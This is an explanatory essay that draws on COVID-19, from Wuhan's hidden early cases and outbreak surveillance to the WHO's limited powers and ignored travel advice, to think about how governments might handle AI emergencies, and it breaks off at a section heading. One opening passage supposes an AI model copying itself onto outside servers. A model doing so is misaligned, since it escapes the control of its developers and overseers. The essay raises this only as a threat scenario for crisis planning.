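# Centralized and Decentralized Government Responses to COVID-19 as Evidence for AI Crisis Governance

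## What centralized and decentralized crisis response mean

COVID-19 is a respiratory disease that doctors first identified in the Chinese city of Wuhan in December 2019. Within about three months the virus had reached most countries, and by the end of 2020 it had killed nearly two million people by official counts. In the same few weeks, almost every government had to decide whether to close borders and schools, whom to test and where to find masks. Countries differed a great deal in who made those decisions. In some, a cabinet or a president decided for everyone, while in others provinces, cities and health agencies each decided within their own jurisdiction.

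A response is centralized when one authority decides for the whole territory and others carry out its decisions. It is decentralized when several authorities decide for their own territory or task, whether or not they coordinate. Most countries did some of both. *Federalism and public health decentralisation in the time of COVID-19*, a working paper from the OECD (an organization of mostly rich countries), describes governments that centralized some health tasks during the first wave and decentralized others. So it makes more sense to ask who controlled a task such as testing or purchasing than whether a whole country was centralized.

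The pandemic also interests people who plan for AI emergencies, meaning sudden events in which an AI system, or its misuse, threatens severe harm faster than ordinary procedures can respond. Examples include a model copying itself onto outside servers or a criminal group using a model to take down hospital networks. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, would have much of the information, while governments would have most of the legal power to act, each within its own territory. Governments have little practice at this. Setting aside how closely a virus resembles software, COVID-19 at least offers an example of a fast threat that crossed borders and hit many differently organized governments at once, whereas an earthquake or a bank failure usually tests one or two.

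### December 2019 to March 2020

A few dates are enough to place most of what follows.

- 31 December 2019: Health authorities in Wuhan publicly report a cluster of pneumonia cases of unknown cause.
- 11 January 2020: Researchers publish the first genome sequence of the new virus.
- 20 January: Chinese officials confirm that the virus passes from person to person.
- 23 January: China seals off Wuhan.
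- 30 January: The World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, declares a public health emergency of international concern. This is the formal alarm that its Director-General can raise under the International Health Regulations, the binding treaty rules on how states report and respond to health threats that may cross borders.
- Late February: Doctors in northern Italy find a large local outbreak.
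- 9 March: Italy announces a lockdown of the whole country.
- 11 March: The WHO's Director-General calls the outbreak a pandemic.
- 23 and 24 March: The United Kingdom and then India announce national lockdowns.

### Legal form, actual decisions and level

A federal state's constitution reserves powers to its states, provinces or Länder (the German and Austrian regions). In a unitary state, the central government holds final authority, even where it has delegated much of it. This legal distinction predicts rather poorly how a country behaves in a crisis, and arguments about COVID-19 and federalism often go wrong because people assume a country's constitution shows who ran its response.

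India is a federation, but its central government used disaster-management powers to lock down the whole country, and the states could decide on movement restrictions only later. Thailand is a unitary state, but it gave power to provincial governors, supported by disease-control committees. Both cases come from *Thinking politically about intersectoral action*, a comparison of how governments worked across sectors during the pandemic. Regional governments have exclusive powers over health policy in both the United Kingdom and Italy, but Toubeau, in *The responses of multi-level states to the crisis of Covid-19*, found no coordination in the United Kingdom and centralization in Italy.

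The answer can also change from week to week. Switzerland normally leaves most policy to its 26 cantons, but its Epidemics Act moves decisions to the national government in steps, from a "normal" to a "special" to an "extraordinary" situation. As *From Public Health Policy to Impact for COVID-19* recounts, the Federal Council declared the special situation on 28 February 2020, three days after the first confirmed case, and banned events with more than 1,000 visitors. On 11 March the canton of Ticino, which had the heaviest disease burden, declared its own state of emergency. Other cantons then tightened their rules, and the national government announced school closures. Switzerland later moved decisions back toward the cantons. A dataset with one column for "federal" doesn't record these shifts, so studies that compare death rates in federal and unitary countries call for caution.

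Whether a response counts as centralized also depends on the level at which it is viewed, so any claim that centralization "worked" should specify the level. When a governor closes every school in a state, the decision is centralized relative to the towns but decentralized relative to the federal government. A national lockdown is highly centralized within a country, but globally it is one of nearly two hundred separate national decisions. China's response was highly centralized at home and also part of a very dispersed global response.

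How many authorities make decisions is also a separate question from whether they coordinate. *Dr. Johanna Schnabel zum Management der Corona-Krise im Föderalismus* (Freie Universität Berlin, 2021), a notice of a study by Yvonne Hegele and Johanna Schnabel, describes the study's two separate scales, centralized to decentralized and unilateral to coordinated. Austria, Germany and Switzerland, three neighboring federations, differed substantially on these scales. A companion paper, *Explaining Intergovernmental Coordination during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Schnabel and Hegele, 2021), distinguishes vertical coordination, between the national government and the regions, from horizontal coordination, among the regions themselves. Vertical coordination usually takes place through an intergovernmental council, a standing meeting where national and regional heads of government agree on joint measures.

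### Polycentric governance

The idea that many authorities can coordinate without a commander comes from a dispute about American cities. Reformers in the mid-twentieth century saw the overlapping towns, districts and agencies around each large city as chaos and wanted to merge them into one government. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) called this ideal of a single dominant center "Gargantua". They proposed the word "polycentric" for the existing arrangement of many formally independent decision centers, and they left open, as an empirical question, whether the centers in any given place worked together as a system.

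In *Polycentricity*, Vincent Ostrom (1972) later admitted that he and his two coauthors had neglected an important point, which he took from the philosopher Michael Polanyi: independent centers need a general system of rules within which they can adjust to one another. Polycentric governance therefore means many independent centers of decision that take account of one another under shared rules. This is narrower than decentralization, which includes regions that simply ignore each other. Polycentric governance also excludes Thailand's arrangement in 2020, when governors decided a great deal but used power that the capital had lent them and could take back.

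Ostrom held that the efficiency of such systems depends on three conditions: the units of government must match the scale of the effects they deal with, they must be able to cooperate where it benefits them all, and another body must be available to settle their conflicts. A contagious virus makes the first condition hard to meet because it spreads over an area larger than any canton or country. Efficiency in a pandemic therefore depends mostly on the other two.

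According to *High politics in the Low Countries*, Belgium's federal government and regions set up a call center for contact tracing together, but could not establish who was responsible for a contact-tracing app. The friction lasted until the supreme administrative court struck down a federal attempt to legislate, on the ground that preventive health care belonged to the regions. Belgium did have a body to settle the conflict, but going through a court was slow.

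Elinor Ostrom, Vincent's wife and collaborator, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, tested the idea in the 1970s with teams that compared American police forces. They found no case in which a large central department outperformed smaller ones that served similar neighborhoods. But for support work such as radio communication and crime laboratories, areas with only a few producers were more efficient. The best arrangement therefore depended on the task, even within one public service. The police studies are weaker evidence about epidemics than they may seem, because infections, unlike burglaries, can double every few days and spread from one suburb to the next.

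### The case for central decisions

In economics, a spillover is a cost or benefit that one jurisdiction's decision creates for others. Suppose closing the bars in one region would cost that region 10 million euros, save its own residents 8 million in illness, and save the region next door another 5 million. The bars ought to close, because the total benefit of 13 million exceeds the cost. A government responsible for both regions would close them, but a regional government that counts only its own residents would leave them open because it would count only 8 million of the benefit.

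The American economist Wallace Oates built the standard theory of which level of government should provide a service in 1972. He assumed that a central government supplies the same thing everywhere, which wastes money where local needs differ, while local governments tailor what they supply but neglect the effects on their neighbors, called spillovers. The best assignment depends on which loss is bigger. Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, offered a guideline, though no absolute rule, that a service should go to the lowest level of government whose territory contains both its benefits and its costs. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, review the models that followed. In a well-known one by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate, local decisions do better when spillovers are below a certain strength, and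 central decisions do better above it.

Infection looks like a case far above the threshold. Stay-at-home orders in one place reduce the virus circulating next door, although they could also spread it if people drive over the border to open restaurants. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study of American counties in which the reduction was the larger effect. This implies that local governments acting alone will restrict too little, as in the example of the bars. The same review reports a calculation that more than two-thirds of American deaths in the first wave could have been avoided if the federal government had copied the earliest and strictest states. But that calculation measures the value of early, strict policy, not whether the federal government would have chosen it if given the power.

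Agrawal and colleagues favor a center that decides for everyone but sets different rules for different regions, since the disease and the economic cost of restrictions both varied by place. In theory, this is better than either uniform national rules or local control. Oates argued in 2002 that such a center was unlikely, because a national agency rarely knows enough about each locality, and even when it does, voters and politicians press for equal treatment. I think the two camps disagree mainly about whether a national government can learn about local conditions and set different rules for them. If it can, the spillover argument for centralization mostly outweighs the case for local control. If it can't, either people in places with hardly any cases live under rules written for the worst-hit city, or the worst-hit city waits until the rest of the country is ready.

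In theory, too, spillovers do not necessarily require central command. A national government can pay regions part of the cost of measures that help their neighbors. In some models, regions strike efficient bargains on their own, though Agrawal and colleagues regard those results as exceptions. *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* (2007) also shows that larger spillovers can narrow the center's advantage where local governments would spend more than the central one, because everyone gains from their neighbors' higher spending.

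### The case for dispersed decisions

The oldest argument for decentralization is local knowledge. In early March 2020, a hospital director in Bergamo knew how many beds were left sooner and more precisely than officials at a ministry in Rome did.

Another argument for decentralization is that regions can try different measures and copy what works elsewhere. Oates (1999) surveyed this idea, called "laboratory federalism", in *An Essay on Fiscal Federalism*. It requires somebody to collect comparable results, and it takes time. The effect of a new restriction took around two weeks to show up in case numbers, which is quick for public policy but slow when infections are growing exponentially. The delay occurred because infected people need days to fall ill and more days to get a test result.

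Finally, a dispersed system has no single point of failure. If one government misjudges the threat, others can still judge it correctly. This benefit is real but easy to overstate.

### What a week costs

If cases double every three days, as reported cases did in several European countries in early March 2020, a week's delay multiplies them by about 5 (2^(7/3)) and a two-week delay by about 25 (2^(14/3)). If a council of regional leaders needs three extra days to agree on a measure, cases double in the meantime. Delay matters much less when growth is slow. With cases doubling every two weeks, a week's delay adds about 40 percent.

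In a simplified example, ten regions have 100 cases each, no one travels between them, and a lockdown freezes the count. If a central government acts at once, the total stays at 1,000. If it acts two weeks late, the total is about 25,000. If the regions decide for themselves, and nine act at once while one acts two weeks late, the total is about 3,400, including about 2,500 in the late region.

The dispersed system looks much safer here only because it is compared with a central government that fails. If the central government and each region have the same one-in-five chance of being two weeks late, the expected total is about 5,900 cases under either arrangement. Dispersal by itself only narrows the range of outcomes, making both the catastrophe and the perfect response rarer.

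Which approach works better depends on factors the example leaves out. Travel from the late region reinfects the nine that acted, which favors centralization. If late regions copy neighbors that have acted, the fourteen days may shrink to four, which favors decentralization. If all ten regions listen to the same mistaken adviser, they will all be late, and decentralization will not protect them.

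### Four tests

This gives four tests for any task in the response, whether a laboratory, a cabinet or a treaty body carried it out.

Speed is the time from the first credible warning to a measure that takes effect. An announcement does not stop the clock.

Error correction means noticing that a policy is failing and changing it. It matters most for governments that moved fast, because they acted on the least information.

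One drawback of having several centers do the same job is duplicated work. Ostrom warned against assuming that overlap is waste, because agencies that look alike may serve different needs. He gave the example of the FBI and the state and local police. In an emergency, overlap can also provide a backup. If two laboratories develop the same test and one version doesn't work, the other still might. But states gain no backup by bidding against each other for the same masks.

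Separate decisions are coordinated when they fit together where they affect each other. Clear rules about who decides what seem to help more than goodwill. *Decentralisation in Times of Crisis* compared Germany and Italy. Germany had an established division of powers over health care and emergencies, which remained intact through the pandemic. In Italy, the law on health care was unclear, and the pandemic worsened existing conflicts between the state and the regions.

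## Detecting the outbreak through informal and official channels

News of the outbreak could leave Wuhan through China's national computer system for reporting infectious diseases or through doctors' group chats. It got out first through the chats. Within about a day of the first leaks, volunteer websites, Taiwan's health agency and the WHO all knew that Wuhan had a cluster of unexplained pneumonia. The episode provides only limited evidence that open, dispersed networks detect threats faster than official hierarchies do, because the leaks probably preceded the first public announcement by only hours, and much of the leaked material consisted of official documents.

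### From Wuhan's hospitals to the WHO

In the second half of December 2019, clinicians in Wuhan noticed clusters of unusual pneumonia and sent samples for genetic sequencing. The results pointed to a new coronavirus resembling the one that causes SARS, the respiratory disease that spread from southern China in 2002 and 2003. The clinicians told the local health authorities. This account comes from *COVID-19* (2021), the main report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, a review body that the WHO set up in 2020. According to *Identifying the outbreak signal of COVID-19*, one hospital told the city and provincial health departments on 29 December about patients who all worked at the Huanan seafood market.

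On 30 December the Wuhan Municipal Health Commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause, and copies were online by that evening. The same day Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, warned former classmates in a private WeChat group about patients with a SARS-like illness. Police reprimanded him on 3 January for spreading false statements. Yang (2026) points out in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better* that Li and other doctors who raised the alarm did not fully understand the outbreak either. Their treatment showed that officials put social stability and control of the story ahead of openness.

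On the morning of 31 December, the Chinese business site Finance Sina reported on one of the notices, and the news then reached the WHO by three routes:

- ProMED, an outbreak-reporting service run by the International Society for Infectious Diseases, published a machine translation of the Sina report. The WHO's monitoring platform, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), picked that up and alerted headquarters.
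- Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control saw the media reports and emailed the WHO to ask for more information.
- The Wuhan commission posted a public bulletin that afternoon about 27 cases. Staff at the WHO's China office noticed it and told the regional office.

None of the three was a notification from the Chinese government. The wording of the first outbreak notice (WHO, 2020) obscured this by saying that the WHO's China office "was informed" of the cases, and researchers later repeated the mistaken claim that Chinese authorities had notified the organization. They thus credited the official channel with detection that came through leaks, journalists and web monitoring.

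In a later political fight over Taiwan's email, US President Donald Trump cited it as evidence of a cover-up, and Taiwan, which is not a WHO member, said that it had warned of human-to-human transmission. The Hindu printed the text as Taiwan's health minister read it out. It mentions "at least seven atypical pneumonia cases" and includes the phrase "cases have been isolated for treatment", but it does not mention transmission between people. Taiwan also passed on the Wuhan authorities' belief that the illness was not SARS and asked the WHO to share what it knew.

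Taiwan CDC's *The facts regarding Taiwan's email to alert WHO* (2020) defends the email's wording. It argues that "atypical pneumonia" commonly means SARS in China, and that a public health professional could infer from the isolation of patients that the disease might be contagious. It adds that the agency could not state this inference as fact because Taiwan had no cases of its own. The defense is reasonable, but it implies that the email was a well-informed question rather than a warning that the WHO hid.

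Taiwan learned of the outbreak when media monitors at Taiwan's health agency spotted social media posts about the Wuhan cases, according to Science Times' *A Look Into the 'Ignored' Email from Taiwan to WHO* (2020). Someone had already deleted the original post, but users had put a screenshot of it on PTT, a popular Taiwanese forum. On open networks, deleting a post doesn't suppress the information if someone has already copied it to a site outside the censor's reach.

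### How Wuhan bypassed China's reporting system

China had built its reporting system to stop local governments from hiding outbreaks, as they had done with SARS. Before 2004, disease reports went up the hierarchy monthly, one level at a time. *Centralization vs. Decentralization in COVID-19 Responses* (Lv, Luo and Duckett, 2021) describes the system that replaced this. A doctor tells the hospital's public health department, which enters the case online. The software then alerts the district's disease-control center and stores the record in a national database that officials in Beijing can read. The Regulatory Review's *The Delayed Response in Wuhan Reveals Legal Holes* (2020) quotes the country's health minister as claiming in 2013 that 98 percent of hospitals and clinics at or above county level were connected and that average reporting time had fallen from five days to four hours. In July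 2019, national officials rehearsed for the arrival of a novel coronavirus.

Wuhan's hospitals phoned their early cases in to local disease-control centers instead of entering them in the national reporting system. On 30 December, the commission told hospitals to email it a list of cases by four that afternoon. In early January, a case could be entered in the national system only after the city and then the province had approved it. Doctors at Wuhan Central Hospital later said that an instruction to report cautiously had turned into an effort not to report at all. George Gao, the director of China's national disease-control center, had said in the spring of 2019 that he was "very confident" there would be no second SARS. According to Yang, Gao learned of the outbreak from social media on 30 December.

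Lv and colleagues attribute this to how authority was divided. The national center ran the software but could not compel hospitals to use it, and the rule that hospitals must report unknown diseases within two hours was not legally binding. After SARS, China had also put local governments in charge of every health emergency below the most serious level, including deciding when to warn the public. Local health officials therefore answered to the mayor, who controlled their careers, and received only advice from the health ministry. The careers of mayors and governors depended on economic growth and social stability. Wuhan held its annual political meetings from 6 to 10 January, and Hubei province held its own from 11 to 17 January. Wuhan reported no new confirmed cases between 5 and 17 January.

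A change in the case definition helped keep the count flat. Wuhan's commission required a link to the Huanan market to confirm a case, although the ministry's experts had set no such condition. The count therefore left out anyone who caught the virus from a relative or a patient, whose cases would have revealed human-to-human spread. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021) reports that later studies linked only 55 to 66 percent of the early laboratory-confirmed patients to the market. The rule would have excluded at least a third of them.

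The same days also support a more favorable reading. Nautilus' *What Really Inflamed the Coronavirus Epidemic* stresses that Wuhan's disease-control center notified its superiors on 29 December, a day before Li's message, and that the commission then asked every hospital for cases. Good Authority recounts that the provincial government told a similar story in February 2020, when it honored the doctor Zhang Jixian for getting her hospital to report. This conflicts with Yang's account of how Gao found out, though word may have reached some offices in Beijing and not others. Experts from the capital were in Wuhan by 31 December, which was fast. The official chain performed worst in the following three weeks, when it should have been counting cases and warning people.

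China had centralized the database but left each city the power to withhold data, so one local government could disable the national warning system. The failure therefore shouldn't be attributed to centralization. Lv and colleagues conclude that outbreak data should be more centralized and that health authorities should be able to enforce reporting, but they admit that this assumes the national center would put the public ahead of the Party. Screenshots and foreign websites were useful because no single office could stop them all.

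### How event-based surveillance works

Event-based surveillance means looking for signs of outbreaks in news, rumors, clinicians' messages and online posts. Health agencies use it alongside indicator-based surveillance, which counts official cases and laboratory results. Event-based systems differ mainly in how much of the work people do.

ProMED, started in 1994, relies on experts worldwide who send in reports and moderators who add comments. HealthMap, launched by Boston Children's Hospital in 2006, is semi-automated and collects stories from Google News and official sites. A French system called PADI-web does much the same for animal diseases. BlueDot, a Canadian company, sells automated alerts and sent its clients one about Wuhan on 31 December. EIOS collects from many such sources, including ProMED. Several systems may therefore repeat a single newspaper story, so three alerts that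 all trace back to Finance Sina count as one piece of evidence.

The systems first filter articles by search terms. A search for a named disease can miss a new one, so they also search for combinations of symptoms. *Monitoring online media reports for early detection of unknown diseases* (Valentin, Mercier and colleagues, 2020) tested three of these systems and found that symptom searches produced 150 of the 275 relevant articles that PADI-web collected up to 26 January. The other 125 came from searches for named animal diseases, which worked partly by luck, because journalists kept comparing the new illness with bird flu or reporting that doctors had ruled bird flu out.

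People then remove the mistakes. Valentin and colleagues read 333 articles and discarded 58 as irrelevant, even though they already knew which outbreak they were looking for. At EpiWatch, an Australian system, epidemiologists correct the disease and place that the software assigns to each report, and the program learns from the corrections. A good moderator also spots what is missing. In ProMED's *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019), the moderator wrote that the online chatter reminded her of the first SARS rumors, asked whether anyone had ruled out Legionnaires' disease, and requested clinical details. She also praised the local government's transparency, which shows how little an experienced reader could tell from outside.

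### How many days the informal channels gained

Valentin and colleagues credit ProMED with a one-day lead over the first official notice, and HealthMap and PADI-web with none. ProMED's lead is based on its post's time stamp, 23:59 on 30 December. But the post quotes a phone call that a Chinese reporter made on the morning of 31 December, so it can't have been published on the 30th, Wuhan time. ProMED's parent society is based near Boston, and if the stamp is in US Eastern time, the post appeared at 12:59 p.m. on 31 December in China. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada puts Wuhan's official bulletin at 1:38 p.m. that day, which would reduce ProMED's lead to 39 minutes.

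Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) make the largest claim, in *Using WeChat, a Chinese Social Media App, for Early Detection*. They tracked daily keyword use on WeChat and found that "Feidian", the Chinese short name for SARS, began to rise on 15 December, 16 days before the announcement. They suggest that doctors were already discussing suspicious cases. Yet by their own count only 5 to 11 known patients had symptoms by that date, and WeChat has over a billion users. The formula for the keyword index is secret, and the study includes no statistical test because nobody knows what level of keyword use should count as an alarm. Use of "SARS" also jumped at the start of December, for unclear reasons, and searches from Hubei on Baidu, China's main search engine, did not rise until 30 December.

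The main weakness is that researchers chose the keyword after they knew about the outbreak. Suppose an agency had watched 20 words in each of 50 cities, and each of those 1,000 series crossed its threshold by chance once in 1,000 days. The agency would get about one false alarm a day. A retrospective study of Wuhan covers a single alarm that turned out to be true and leaves out the others, which the agency would have had to investigate. The Independent Panel makes a similar point about the whole period, that what now looks obvious was radically uncertain to the people who had to decide.

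A search of news reports gave a much weaker signal. Kpozehouen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Using Open-Source Intelligence to Detect Early Signals of COVID-19 in China*, searched EpiWatch, Google and Baidu for pneumonia reports from October 2019. They found 11 before the end of the year, against 12 in the same months of 2018. One, dated 26 December, mentioned a suspected novel coronavirus, but its link no longer worked. They suspect censorship, which is plausible, though a small outbreak in flu season would also produce few news reports. If censors did remove reports, this also shows a limit of the method, because software that scans the news depends on what newspapers can print.

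Informal signals may have appeared further ahead of official confirmation where official testing was weak. *Using open-source intelligence to identify early signals of COVID-19 in Indonesia* (Thamtono, Moa and MacIntyre, 2021) found that reports of unexplained pneumonia rose from late January 2020, more than a month before the government confirmed its first COVID-19 cases on 2 March. Thirty of the 304 pneumonia cases counted in the study came before that date. It is unknown whether those patients had COVID-19.

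Shen, AbdelMalik and colleagues (2026), in *Early Detection Intervals for Evaluating Event-Based Surveillance System*, review earlier evaluations in which event-based systems detected outbreaks anywhere from one day after official reports to 20 days before them. They warn that a very early alert may be unrelated to the outbreak that follows, and that slow official reporting makes any alternative look fast. One study they cite found that event-based systems detected only 9.2 percent of seasonal flu outbreaks within a four-week window.

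Their alternative is to measure the time available for an early warning. For the Omicron variant in 117 countries, they measured the time from the earliest genetic evidence of the variant's arrival to the first detectable rise in reported cases. The median gap was 28 days, and in half the countries it was between 18 and 44 days. An alert during that gap could give warning before reported cases rose. In low-income countries the median was only 16 days, though the variant probably arrived there earlier than the data show because sequencing was scarce. The dataset does not yet show how often any system raised the alarm in time.

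### From alarm to confirmation

The open networks provided little new information after the first alerts. On 5 January, ProMED was still asking for information under the heading *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2020). On 8 January, it relied on the Wall Street Journal to report that scientists had identified a new coronavirus. Its moderators had no right to see patient records or enter a hospital. Taiwan's inquiries also yielded little. The WHO replied briefly that it had forwarded the message to experts, and the Chinese authorities sent a press release.

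The WHO had the treaty power to request verification from China, and it did so on 3 January. China supplied initial information on 44 cases that day, and on 5 January the WHO alerted all governments. Official confirmation that the virus spread between people came only on 20 January. Until then, even China's health minister could not compel Wuhan to act. He reportedly suggested restricting mass gatherings on 15 January, but three days later a residential district in the city held its annual New Year banquet.

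Dispersed observers did better at challenging Wuhan's interpretation of the cases. Yang argues that officials and their experts had plenty of data, including several genome sequences, but interpreted it assuming that the danger came from animals at the market. Specialists in Hong Kong and Shenzhen suspected human-to-human spread relatively early, and visiting experts from Hong Kong and Taiwan asked their hosts awkward questions in mid-January. Thailand confirmed a case on 13 January, and Japan reported one soon after. Both countries had done their own tests, which provided independent evidence that nobody in Wuhan could alter. China's government still took another week to change its public position.

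### Changes since 2020

China has since tried to build some of this openness into its official system. A revised infectious-disease law took effect in September 2025 and a new public health emergency law that November. According to Yang, legislators added immunity for people who report outbreaks and made it easier to act before anyone has identified the pathogen. Provinces must now take tips from the public through hotlines and WeChat accounts, and a measure announced in February 2026 pays the first person to report a major outbreak. Yang doubts that these changes remove the political pressures on local officials. No outbreak on the scale of Wuhan's has tested the new rules.

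The WHO released a second version of EIOS in October 2025. Philip AbdelMalik of the WHO's epidemic-intelligence department coauthored the 2026 Omicron study, so the organization is at least helping to develop a way to evaluate such systems. ProMED's position is more fragile. In 2023 its parent society ran short of money and announced plans to charge for access, and a group of moderators stopped work in protest, partly over unpaid wages.

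## The World Health Organization's powers and how it used them

By the evening of 31 December 2019, the WHO knew about the pneumonia cluster in Wuhan, though China's government had not notified it. The International Health Regulations (IHR), revised in 2005 after SARS and binding on 196 states, determined what it could do next. The WHO could ask any government a question and expect an answer within a day. It could not send inspectors uninvited, punish a false answer or order other countries to prepare. These limits explain much of what happened over the next ten weeks, but the WHO's leaders also chose not to use some of the freedom they had.

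### What governments owed the WHO

WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) require a government to notify the organization of any event on its territory that might become a public health emergency of international concern, within 24 hours of assessing it. Officials must report an event that meets at least two of four criteria: it has a serious impact on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of international spread, or it carries a significant risk of travel and trade restrictions. A cluster of pneumonia caused by something that looked like SARS probably met that threshold before the end of December.

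The 24 hours for notifying the WHO start once national officials have assessed the event, and they should be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours. If Beijing learned of the cluster on 30 December, its deadline was about 2 January, and it was roughly a day late when it gave the WHO its first case information on 3 January. A government must also keep sending timely, accurate and detailed information afterward. China fell much further short of this duty. Wuhan reported no new cases for almost two weeks in January, and the WHO had no independent way to check.

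The Regulations also let the WHO use unofficial reports. The WHO must ask the government concerned to verify a report before acting on it, and the government has 24 hours to reply and share what it knows. The WHO's regional office first asked China for information on 1 January.

A government's reports to the WHO are confidential at first. In general, the WHO may not share them with other states until it has declared an emergency, confirmed that the disease has spread internationally or found that one of a few other conditions applies, and it must consult the government before doing so. It may inform the public only if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative account. Leaks and the city's own bulletin had already made the Wuhan outbreak public, which probably made it easier for the WHO to post about it on 4 January and publish a notice the next day.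 If China had kept the outbreak secret, the WHO would have been much less free to disclose it.

The Director-General alone decides whether to declare an international emergency, which is legally defined as an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. He must consult the affected government and an Emergency Committee of experts he selects, at least one of whom the affected government should have nominated. That government may present its views, but neither it nor the committee can veto his decision. After declaring an emergency, he issues temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless he extends them. The declaration is the strongest alarm in international health law, but it does not oblige governments to act, because the recommendations are non-binding.

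### What the WHO lacked

The WHO could offer to help investigate an outbreak, but it could not enter a country without permission. If the government refused its help, the WHO could share what it knew with other states. On 15 January it reached an agreement with China to visit Wuhan, and its first team arrived on 20 January, 19 days after the regional office's first request for information. The WHO also could not check how well countries had prepared. Governments graded their own readiness, giving themselves an average of 64 out of 100, and the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response found that neither these scores nor outside rankings predicted how countries performed.

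The Regulations contain no penalties. States that disagree about the rules must negotiate, and arbitration is compulsory only for those that have agreed to it in advance. Disputes between the WHO and a state go to the World Health Assembly, where all the member states sit. These arrangements barely met Vincent Ostrom's condition that some other body be available to settle conflicts.

The WHO also had little control over its own money. The Independent Panel called the WHO's funding precarious and a major risk to its independence. The Panel recommended that membership fees cover two-thirds of the base budget and that donors stop attaching conditions to the rest. An organization that depends on earmarked donations has good reason to avoid offending a large member such as China or the United States.

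### The decisions of 23 and 30 January

Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Director-General, convened the Emergency Committee by teleconference on 22 January. Its members disagreed, and the committee advised that the outbreak did not yet qualify as a public health emergency of international concern. After Wuhan announced its lockdown, he called them back on 23 January to hear more from Chinese officials. According to WHO's (2020) statement on the meeting, the officials reported 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths. They also described fourth-generation cases in Wuhan, meaning the virus had passed from one person to another at least three times in a row. A preliminary estimate suggested that each patient infected 1.4 to 2.5 others. The committee remained divided and offered to meet again in about ten days.

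Several committee members thought it was too early to declare an emergency because of the "restrictive and binary nature" of a declaration. The legal definition of an emergency does not include this consideration. On 23 January it was hard to deny that the outbreak put other countries at risk, since Thailand, Japan and South Korea already had cases. These members seem to have been weighing the effects of a declaration, probably mainly on travel and trade, and they preferred no declaration when the only alternative was a full one. The committee asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. The Independent Panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January.

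Tedros could have declared the emergency anyway. Scoop's *Coronavirus* (2020) reported that he instead called the outbreak an emergency in China but not yet a global one. He used that power in July 2022, when he declared mpox an international emergency although his committee had not reached agreement.

The committee met again on 30 January, after Tedros had returned from a trip to China. Confirmed cases there had risen from 557 to 7,711 in one week, though some of the rise probably came from laboratories confirming earlier infections. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting* (2020) gives 83 cases in 18 other countries, only 7 of them in people who had not traveled to China. The Independent Panel later put the number of cases outside China at 98. This time the committee agreed that the outbreak qualified as an emergency, and Tedros declared one that day. The committee believed that countries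 could still interrupt the spread if they found and isolated cases early, traced contacts and promoted social distancing.

### February 2020

Most governments did little in response to the WHO's alarm. On 4 February, Tedros reported 176 cases in 24 countries outside China. By 11 March, there were 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries. The Independent Panel calls February 2020 a "lost month" in which governments could and should have curtailed the epidemic. Only a minority had introduced comprehensive measures, and a handful of those had done so before confirming a case.

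The Panel says governments waited because they underestimated the threat, did not know how to respond, and waiting seemed less costly than acting while the danger was uncertain. A finance minister in February could estimate the cost of closing schools but not the cost of leaving them open. Testing rules also made the danger look smaller. At first, countries mostly tested people who had symptoms and had recently been in Wuhan, so nearly all the cases they found had a link to China. Wuhan's health commission had made much the same mistake in January when it required a link to the seafood market.

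The Panel reviewed policy in 28 countries, chosen to include the lowest, highest and median death rates, and found that countries that recognized the threat early fared much better. Because the Panel chose the countries by outcome, its review can show that early action and low death rates went together, but not how many outbreaks the same measures would have stopped elsewhere.

The name of the WHO's warning may have been part of the problem. Few people outside public health knew that a "public health emergency of international concern" was the WHO's highest alert, and during February people outside the field pressed it to call the outbreak a pandemic. The Regulations did not define that word or attach any consequences to it. Tedros used it on 11 March, and many governments acted within the next two weeks. By then many of those governments also had local outbreaks and filling hospitals, which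 could explain the change just as well, so the timing does not show that a plainer word in January would have worked.

In an interview with The Japan Times (2021), Panel member Joanne Liu blamed China for losing a few days, the WHO for losing perhaps a week before the declaration, and about 90 percent of countries for losing four to six weeks. Her figure for China looks too low, because officials in Wuhan stayed silent for much of January. Even if China lost three weeks, most other governments would still account for the longest delay. But a week lost at the start matters more, because contact tracing might still stop the outbreak while cases are few.

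### The travel advice

Governments disregarded the WHO most openly over travel. On 30 January its Emergency Committee recommended no restrictions on travel or trade. The next day the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China, and Australia and Singapore announced similar measures at about the same time. By April nearly every country was restricting entry in some way.

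States did not necessarily break WHO rules by ignoring its advice. A state may go further than the WHO recommends if it relies on scientific principles and the available evidence, and no reasonable alternative would restrict travel less. A state that turns away travelers or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, must explain its reasons to the WHO within 48 hours of imposing the measure. The WHO can then ask the state to reconsider, which is the last step in the procedure.

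Whether the advice was sound depended on how a government would use the time a travel ban gained. If imported infections start a local epidemic that doubles every three days, a ban that stops nine in ten of those infections delays the epidemic by a little over three doublings, or about ten days. That delay helps a country a lot if it spends the ten days setting up laboratories and contact tracing, but very little if it assumes the border will protect it.

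The advice also supported the outbreak reporting system, which depends on countries not punishing each other for reporting. Governments report outbreaks more readily if they won't be punished for it, and the losses can be large. South Korea lost $2.6 billion in tourism revenue in 2015 during an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, that had only 185 cases, according to the Independent Panel. When scientists in South Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, dozens of countries closed their borders to travelers from southern Africa within days. Such closures create a spillover like the ones described earlier, because the country that closes its border gets all of the extra time, while the whole world is harmed if the next country decides not to report an outbreak.

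### Deference or access

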